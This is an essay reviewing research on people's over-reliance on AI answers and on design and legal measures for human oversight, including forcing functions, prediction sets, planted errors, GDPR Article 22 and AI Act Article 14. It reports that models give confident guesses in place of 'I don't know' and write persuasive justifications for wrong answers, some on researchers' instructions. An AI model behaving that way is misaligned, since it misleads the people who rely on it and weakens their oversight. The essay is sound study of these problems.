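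The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the paper does not test it by training the same model under both scoring systems. Human raters may be another cause. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a model trained on their ratings learns to give confident answers. If so, changing the tests would solve only part of the problem.

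Others think that false answers are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the true answer to every possible question. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could look up answers in a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions seem compatible, because "I don't know" is not the true answer either and would count as a failure under the proof. A reader deciding whether to check an answer would much prefer "I don't know" to an invented date.

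### What readers infer from wording and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Across several experiments, 301 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

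For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

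On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so the sample contained many hard ones and the models got only 50% to 55% right. Readers used to more accurate answers from chatbots would start with too high an estimate. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

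The researchers then had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest replies, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. Readers believed longer replies more, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with no explanation (57%).

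The wording also had a strong effect. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their final answers did not become more accurate, since most readers lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A reader at home could make better use of a warning by looking the answer up.

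In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Small differences in phrasing can also have large effects. People relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may be only eight judgements. Even so, developers have little reason to assume that readers will treat the two phrases alike.

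Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) compared first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt in AI answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Even with first-person doubt, people still followed some wrong answers.

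### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they distinguish it from sensible delegation, such as using a calculator, and consider it broader than automation bias. In their view, people who surrender stop reasoning and treat the machine's judgement as their own.

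The experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

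| | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. On puzzles the chatbot got wrong, people consulted it 52.8% of the time, and their overall accuracy was 14.3 points lower than that of the group without a chatbot. If the two groups would otherwise have done equally well, and the chatbot had no effect on puzzles where people didn't consult it, then it turned about 27 right answers into wrong ones for every 100 consultations.

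People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. They were also more accurate overall, at about 51% compared with 46%, so roughly half of the extra confidence was justified.

In another experiment, with 450 people, some earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without money or feedback rejected 20%. Because the same people got both, the experiment can't show which one helped.

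Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to "complacency" also applies to "surrender", because the main evidence for surrender is that people gave the chatbot's answer. Some may have read the rationale and found it convincing. The researchers also told online participants not to use outside aids, so the experiments don't show what employees do when they can open a file or ask a colleague. Wharton Executive Education (2026) nonetheless presented the findings as having significant implications for anyone who manages people.

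### Fewer admissions of ignorance

Marcoccia and colleagues pointed out that Shaw and Nave had not measured whether people decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six difficult questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always allowed participants to withhold an answer. They chose details that a model was unlikely to have read about, and the AI advice was almost always wrong. These were the results when participants had no money at stake:

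| Experiment | How people got the AI's advice | Answers withheld without AI | Answers withheld with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | On request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

In the second experiment, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered their share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. When people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked for advice slightly less often and got 17% right. In the third experiment, which reminded people of the money before every question, they withheld 8% of answers with the AI and 41% without it.

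Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible reliance on a good tool can't explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way to know this in advance. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films has a reason to answer when one offers a suggestion. With those payoffs, answering makes sense for anyone who thinks an answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants' mistake was to trust answers about such obscure details too much, and nothing in the fluent replies indicated that they should trust them less.

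### Learning which assistant to trust

People might correct this mistake as they get to know a particular assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended only right answers with some participants and only wrong answers with others. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much the earlier ones had affected participants' willingness to follow the model.

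| | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference. People began with high trust and lowered it only when they had evidence of errors. Participants could question the model's reasoning, but conversation alone did not give them that evidence. The model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but only with people who were already very confident in their own answer.

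The researchers told this chatbot to argue for a wrong answer, and real chatbots are not always wrong, so the result is more informative about feedback than about everyday error rates.

### Physicians and expert quiz players

Professional knowledge helps people recognise errors, but professionals can still miss some. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as conventional sources. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free recommendations.

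The trial had no group without recommendations, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. We therefore can't tell whether the physicians would have done better alone, only that neither their training nor access to other sources fully protected them.

Laypeople can also fail to benefit from a good answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who used the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not adopt a correct suggestion from the model.

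Experienced users can do much better than either group. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on language models. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% at the end. When their first answer was correct, they switched to an agent's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time.

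When agents and players disagreed, the agents' confidence scores were close to useless for deciding which to trust. In the few decisions where teams cited a score as their reason, they were right 52% of the time. In another part of the game, one agent buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to silence it.

Explanations mattered more than scores. Players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. They also preferred explanations with quotations and familiar wording, though these features were not the best guide to accuracy. The coherence of the reasoning predicted accuracy better than it predicted the players' choices. Agreement could also mislead teams, which usually kept a wrong answer when one agent repeated it and the other agent was right.

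Gor and colleagues observed these decisions without randomly varying the scores or explanations, so better explanations may have accompanied easier questions. The players also knew the subject, committed to an answer before seeing the agents' answers and soon found out who was right. Few people who ask a chatbot for help have all these advantages.

### Checking in everyday use

*The AI Fluency Index*, published by Anthropic, analyzed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 86% of them, users built on or refined earlier replies. When Claude produced finished work such as a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) and to question its reasoning (by 3.1 points).

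These are a developer's own data, and other researchers can't inspect the conversations. The data fit the idea that polished output discourages scrutiny, but the differences are small and have other possible explanations. For example, users can test an app by running it, and the conversation doesn't show whether they checked a date in another window.

Anthropic has also reported on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. Users approved 93% of its requests for permission to act, but this shows little by itself, since most of the requests may have been harmless. New users let it work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they probably stopped approving each step and began watching for problems instead.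 They may also have given it longer and harder tasks that needed more correction.

Surveys can include checks that happen outside the chat window. Koch describes a survey in which 319 professionals reported 936 occasions when they used AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The survey found an association in self-reports, so it can't establish that trust caused people to think less. People may also trust an AI more on easy tasks, which need less thought.

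### Is it the same effect as with labels?

Prose seems to persuade people more than a bare verdict such as a classifier's label, which can look settled but offers no argument. Jones and colleagues found conversations substantially more persuasive than a one-line message that gave the AI's answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people also believed an answer more when it came with an explanation.

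Participants in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments also followed language models more often than human advisers, 83% of the time compared with 65%. The experiments on face matching and on Dutch teachers found no such preference for machines, but they used the same advice for both sources. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the models and the people wrote their own arguments, so participants may have followed the models more often because the models wrote better arguments.

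Reasons also help, because a reader can check them. A quiz player can compare a cited clue with the question, while a caseworker with a risk score of 19 has nothing similar to check. But the model may not have used those reasons to reach its answer. For their multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues first recorded which answer a model thought most likely, then asked it to explain that answer. The model wrote fluent explanations for both right and wrong answers.

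A language model has no fixed list of categories, so it could offer several explanations of a problem or decline to choose one, but it can still present a single explanation as the only one. If a shopkeeper asks why sales fell and gets four clear paragraphs about a new competitor, the answer may not mention that a price rise or roadworks could be to blame. A user of a classifier can at least find out which categories it has. The fall in "I don't know" answers is the closest measurement so far of Ananny's claim that machine categories discourage people from exploring alternatives, though it covers only the alternative of saying "I don't know".

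Users can ask a chatbot for other explanations or for its sources, and the high rate of follow-up messages in Anthropic's data shows that many don't just accept the first reply. There is less evidence that they check other sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a source in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results when there was no summary. Many may have needed only a quick fact. But Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that people made fewer queries with a search tool based on a language model than with a conventional one, and relied too much on its answers when they were wrong.

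Asking a model the same question again can reveal that its answer was a guess, as it did with Kalai's birthday. Asking it to justify its answer is a weaker test, since the models in Jones and colleagues' experiments could produce arguments for either side.

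## Attempts to restore scrutiny by design and by law, 2016 to 2026

Asking a model to defend its answer is a poor way to check that answer, so designers have looked for other ways to get people to examine machine outputs. Some delay the answer or show several at once, and others test reviewers with deliberate errors. European law gives people rights against decisions that no human really made, and will soon require human oversight of many AI systems.

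### Thinking before the answer appears

Someone who sees a machine's answer first may never form one of their own. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they decide, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Hospitals used such steps to guard against hasty diagnoses before researchers tried them with AI.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps with 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. One step made people answer before they saw the recommendation, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. For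 comparison, some people saw the recommendation immediately and others had no AI.

| Correct choices of the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With a forcing step, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw its choice immediately. The forcing step recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost because of the AI's errors.

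Overall accuracy hardly changed. By a rough calculation from the averages, when the AI was right about a meal, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one. This suggests that the steps also led people to reject some good advice.

The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Showing some people in the comparison group the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain made no significant difference either.

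People found the systems with forcing steps more complex. Those who liked and trusted their system more also tended to do worse on the meals it got wrong, so a company that chooses an interface by customer preference may choose one that makes errors easier to miss. Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the rate of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among people who don't, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

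A later experiment gave less encouraging results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra step.

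Ghosh and colleagues concluded that questioning assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. However, people who questioned assumptions over-relied significantly less than the "what if" group, but not significantly less than the group with no extra step. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of judging the AI's work correctly were 0.45 times those of people with no extra step. If 60% of judgements were right without the step, about 40% would be right with it. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group given those questions over-relied more than the group that questioned assumptions.

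*Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a review for the research lab of France's data protection authority, favours arrangements in which people form their own judgement. In one, a person and a machine decide separately and a third party settles any disagreement. If each is right in 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 180 cases and make the same mistake in about 10, which the third party never sees. The arrangement also saves no labour, because a person still has to decide every case. Barot adds that people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

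### Sets of possible answers

A prediction set lists several candidate answers when a classifier is uncertain and only one when it isn't. Engineers usually build these sets with a method called conformal prediction.

Suppose a clinic wants the set to contain the right diagnosis of a rash 90% of the time, which means accepting an error rate, α, of 10%. It runs 99 past photographs with known diagnoses through its classifier and calculates for each one

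s = 1 − p

where p is the softmax share that the classifier gave the correct diagnosis. The clinic sorts the 99 values of s from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up if necessary, where n is the number of photographs. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th. Suppose its value is 0.86. For a new patient, the clinic calculates s for every possible diagnosis and keeps those with a value of 0.86 or less.

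| Diagnosis | Softmax share | s | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 48% | 0.52 | Yes |
| Psoriasis | 31% | 0.69 | Yes |
| Ringworm | 17% | 0.83 | Yes |
| Scabies | 4% | 0.96 | No |

The doctor sees "eczema, psoriasis or ringworm". If a clearer photograph gave eczema 91%, the set would contain only eczema.

The method works because, if the new patient is like the past ones, the s of the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 earlier values. It therefore falls within the first 90 places 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets will be larger.

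But the 90% is an average over possible samples of past cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky sample can produce sets that miss the right answer more than 10% of the time. With a sample of 99 photographs, the true rate of containing the right answer usually lies between about 83% and 95%. The rate could also differ between groups. If a tenth of the patients had dark skin, sets could reach 90% overall while containing the right diagnosis for 93% of light-skinned patients and 63% of dark-skinned ones.

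Prediction sets can include the right answer when a model's single label is wrong. In four cancer classification tasks, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that the set contained the right label for 79.7% of misclassified samples. In one breast cancer case, the set showed uncertainty about HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. A doctor who saw the set would know to order another laboratory test, which makes it more useful than a general warning that the model may be wrong. These results don't show what doctors would do with the sets in practice.

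Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from these sets. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying emotions in online comments or classifying names in sentences. In each task, a third had no help, a third saw the model's top three answers and a third saw a set of answers whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The sets and the top-three lists contained the right answer about equally often.

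In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with the varying sets than with the top three answers. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with the top three. The model alone scored 67.2% on that task, and it was also more accurate than people with sets at classifying names. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

The sets helped most when they contained only one answer. People may have gained mainly by accepting the model's answer when it was confident, as they might with a good confidence score. A set with one answer also looks the same as an ordinary label, so it gives readers no reason to check cases where the model is confidently wrong.

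The trial did not compare prediction sets against a single answer with a confidence score, and the sets did not show the model's probabilities or ranking. A doctor who sees "eczema, psoriasis or ringworm" can't tell that the classifier gave eczema nearly three times the probability it gave ringworm. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined.

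### Choosing only from the set

A designer can also forbid answers outside the system's prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. The strict version let people choose only from the set, while the lenient version added an "Other" option that led to the remaining categories. People were more accurate with the strict version across the range of settings that worked well.

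This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve decisions by giving reviewers more freedom to disagree. In this task, people misused that freedom often enough that removing it helped. On their own, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier, so they had limited knowledge to add. The result might differ for specialists who have evidence the classifier lacks.

The strict version also makes some errors unavoidable, because a person can't choose the right answer if the set omits it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies cases where people would have been right alone but fail because of this restriction. If sets omit the right answer in 50 of 1,000 cases, and people would have got 20 of those right without help, the restriction causes 20 errors, even if it prevents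 many others. Designers can limit how often this happens, but Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between avoiding such harm and improving average accuracy.

Ananny worried that categories discourage people from exploring alternatives. The strict version rules out some alternatives, but it can still raise accuracy when the right answer is usually among the options. These trials did not measure the cases that worried him, in which the designers never listed the right answer.

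### Two suggestions, or the source itself

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether giving people more information about a language model's answer helps them catch its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers according to GPT-5-mini, with a short explanation of each. The researchers chose the questions on which the model was least confident from tests of knowledge, reading and the detection of deception.

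On the 122 questions in the final analysis, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two answers, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. People tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

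Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but participants' accuracy on the questions the model got wrong did not fall. Participants may have followed wrong suggestions on questions they would have got wrong anyway. It is clearer that a second answer does little to help people who can't tell which answer is right. The participants were members of the public, so experts might have made better use of a second answer.

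The other experiment, by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), is the earlier one in which people judged an AI's answers about documents. The 162 participants checked answers about details in three conservation news articles, such as where a study took place. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

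| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated from the rows above) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. People who saw explanations caught far fewer errors, but they made up for it by accepting nearly all of the right answers. People who saw the paragraphs accepted only about 84% of the right answers, so some of their lower acceptance rate came from doubting answers that were right.

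The explanations gave people nothing to check the answers against, since only the other two groups saw text from the article. Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected instead. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The result is therefore a warning about explanations that argue for an answer, and explanations that set out both sides might do better.

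Retrieved paragraphs seem the better aid because they are quick to read and contain the original evidence, but they may leave out something important. When the answer was a list or a summary, people judged it more accurately with the full article than with the model's explanation. The full article may also have been more useful than the paragraphs for those answers.

### Programs that decline to answer

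Under Chow's rule, a program declines to answer when its confidence is too low. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes using prediction sets instead to decide when a program should answer. If the set contains only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system can pass the case to a human expert chosen for their record on similar cases.

This removes the appearance of certainty from the doubtful cases and concentrates people's time on them, but nobody reviews the rest. If a program decides 700 of 1,000 cases itself and gets 2% of them wrong, no reviewer has a chance to catch those 14 errors. People who see only the hard cases may also become less skilled at judging ordinary ones, just as the operators Bainbridge described lost skill when they stopped running the plant by hand.

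Declining to answer helps only if the program declines the questions it is likely to get wrong and the person does better on those questions. Xu and colleagues combined answers that people and GPT-5-mini had given separately, using confidence to decide whose answer to accept. The best combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had given it would have raised accuracy much more. But the model's confidence predicted its errors poorly, and on the deception tests it did no better than chance.

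The study was too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points, and it didn't test specialists. Still, it shows why a system can't simply pass its mistakes to a person. The program can't distinguish a confident error from a confident right answer, so it refers neither to a person.

### Planted errors

Reviewers who rarely see errors can become worse at finding them. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

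Airports deal with this problem by adding artificial threats to real X-ray images. A screener may see a gun in a suitcase, press the alarm and then learn that the software had inserted it. This gives screeners more threats to find and immediate feedback, and lets managers count how many each screener misses. Other organisations could plant errors among the outputs of a risk model or a language model.

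Planted errors might also give reviewers a personal reason to check. The officer in Reno might have checked more if his department had regularly tested him with false matches. Bahner and colleagues found that people checked an aid more after seeing it fail in training, which gives this idea some support.

Planting errors takes reviewers' time, and someone has to remove every planted error before it affects a real person. If the planted errors are too obvious, reviewers learn to recognise them instead of real ones. Frequent planted errors may make reviewers suspicious of correct outputs. A baggage screener sees hundreds of bags in a shift, while a caseworker may spend an hour on one family, so success in baggage screening is weak evidence that the method would work in a child-welfare office.

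### Measuring scrutiny

To know whether its reviewers catch errors, an organisation needs cases where it knows the right answer. The override rate is easier to collect, but a low rate can mean either that reviewers check nothing or that they check everything and find few mistakes.

Suppose two offices each review 200 outputs, 20 of which are wrong, and each changes 10. Assume that changing a wrong output corrects it and that changing a right one creates an error.

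| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs changed | 4 | 10 |
| Right outputs changed | 6 | 0 |
| Share of errors caught | 20% | 50% |
| Errors after review | 22 | 10 |

Office A's reviewers caught 4 of 20 errors but introduced 6 new ones, so the decisions would have been slightly better without their review. They were still better than chance at spotting errors, because 4 of the 10 outputs they changed were wrong, while 10 outputs picked at random would have included only one error on average.

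An office can find wrong outputs by having independent experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer. The sample has to include outputs that reviewers accepted, because the errors they missed are among them. The office can also use outcomes that emerge later, such as whether a borrower defaults, but it won't have these for loans it refused.

Twenty known errors are too few to estimate precisely how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 4 of them, the data are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 6% to 44%. A caught error also doesn't prove that someone opened the file. The best measure therefore combines the share of errors caught with a record of what evidence reviewers opened before they decided. Bahner and colleagues collected such a record in their process control experiment.

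An office could test the effect of displayed confidence by showing two groups of reviewers the same planted errors, marked as 95% confident for one group and 60% for the other. If the 95% group opened fewer files and caught fewer errors, the displayed confidence would be the cause. Comparing ordinary outputs couldn't establish this, because confident errors may also be harder to spot.

### The right to a human decision

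The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed with the person's explicit consent, when a contract requires them, or when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. If the decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

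The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee approve every output without reading it. European data protection authorities said in guidance revised in 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice dealt with a different gap in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

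If the Court had accepted this, Article 22 might not have protected her against either company, because the lender could say its employee had made the decision and the agency could say the lender had. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always led to refusal.

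The Court based its ruling on how strongly the score influenced the lender, and did not specify how much checking an employee must do. Summaries differ on what the judgment says about the lender's staff. Barot reads it more broadly, writing that bank employees never contested the score and that the Court therefore found their intervention not meaningful.

The difference matters because a score can strongly influence decisions even when employees scrutinize it. A bank whose employees verified every score and nearly always found it right would refuse almost everyone with a low score. A court that looked only at outcomes couldn't distinguish this bank from one that checked nothing. But the Court's approach helps the applicant because she doesn't need to prove how an employee handled her score.

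National courts have looked more closely at the human reviewers. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but it had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

In February 2025 the EU Court strengthened the right to an explanation in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Loomis had no comparable right when he objected to the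 secrecy of COMPAS.

An explanation lets a person point out that a score used the wrong income or someone else's debt, but it comes only after the decision and only if the person asks. Article 22 therefore does more to help people challenge particular decisions than to make employees check the thousands that nobody disputes.

### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems even if no one has complained. These include many systems used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Under Article 14, their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

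The article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system recommends a decision. Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong directives after learning about such errors.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts too much of this duty on the companies that make systems. Over-reliance also depends on workplace conditions that the maker can't control, such as how many cases a reviewer has to decide in an hour. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

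Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Such a rule might have prevented some of the American wrongful arrests if the second person had checked alibis and addresses, but it would help much less if both people only compared the same two photographs. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a false match can lead to someone's detention.

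Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. There is therefore no record of how well Article 14 works, and Article 22 remains the main protection for many people in the meantime.

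Systems that decline to answer some cases also raise problems under the GDPR and the AI Act. If a program decides the easy cases alone and sends the rest to a person, its decisions may count as solely automated. Barot considers this arrangement incompatible with both laws unless it includes further layers of human intervention. That seems too sweeping, since Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions, but a designer who relies on one must still provide the safeguards it requires.

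### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight requirements can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although experiments had repeatedly shown that people do this badly. People often miss an algorithm's errors, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

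Green also argues that a government can reassure the public about a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision, so the algorithm may go into use with less opposition. If it then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who should have caught the error. Amoore also doubted the human in the loop, but Green's objection applies even to a simple score that reviewers can understand, if they have only three minutes per case.

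Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan and reject it before the system goes into use. This would shift the burden from the caseworker to the institution.

His evidence that oversight often fails is strong, but it doesn't show that removing the reviewer would be better. In Allegheny County, call workers corrected many scores that a fault had made too low. They had evidence that the program lacked, and a policy can require that reviewers have such evidence. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) write that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Even a conscientious clerk lacks the relevant information if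 she sees only the answers that produced a score.

Laux gave another reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepted that overseers can be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and argued for institutions designed with this in mind. For example, several people could share a decision, and overseers would have to justify their choices and face outside review. This is close to Green's proposal, though Laux wanted to repair the AI Act's oversight duty instead of treating it as a mistake.

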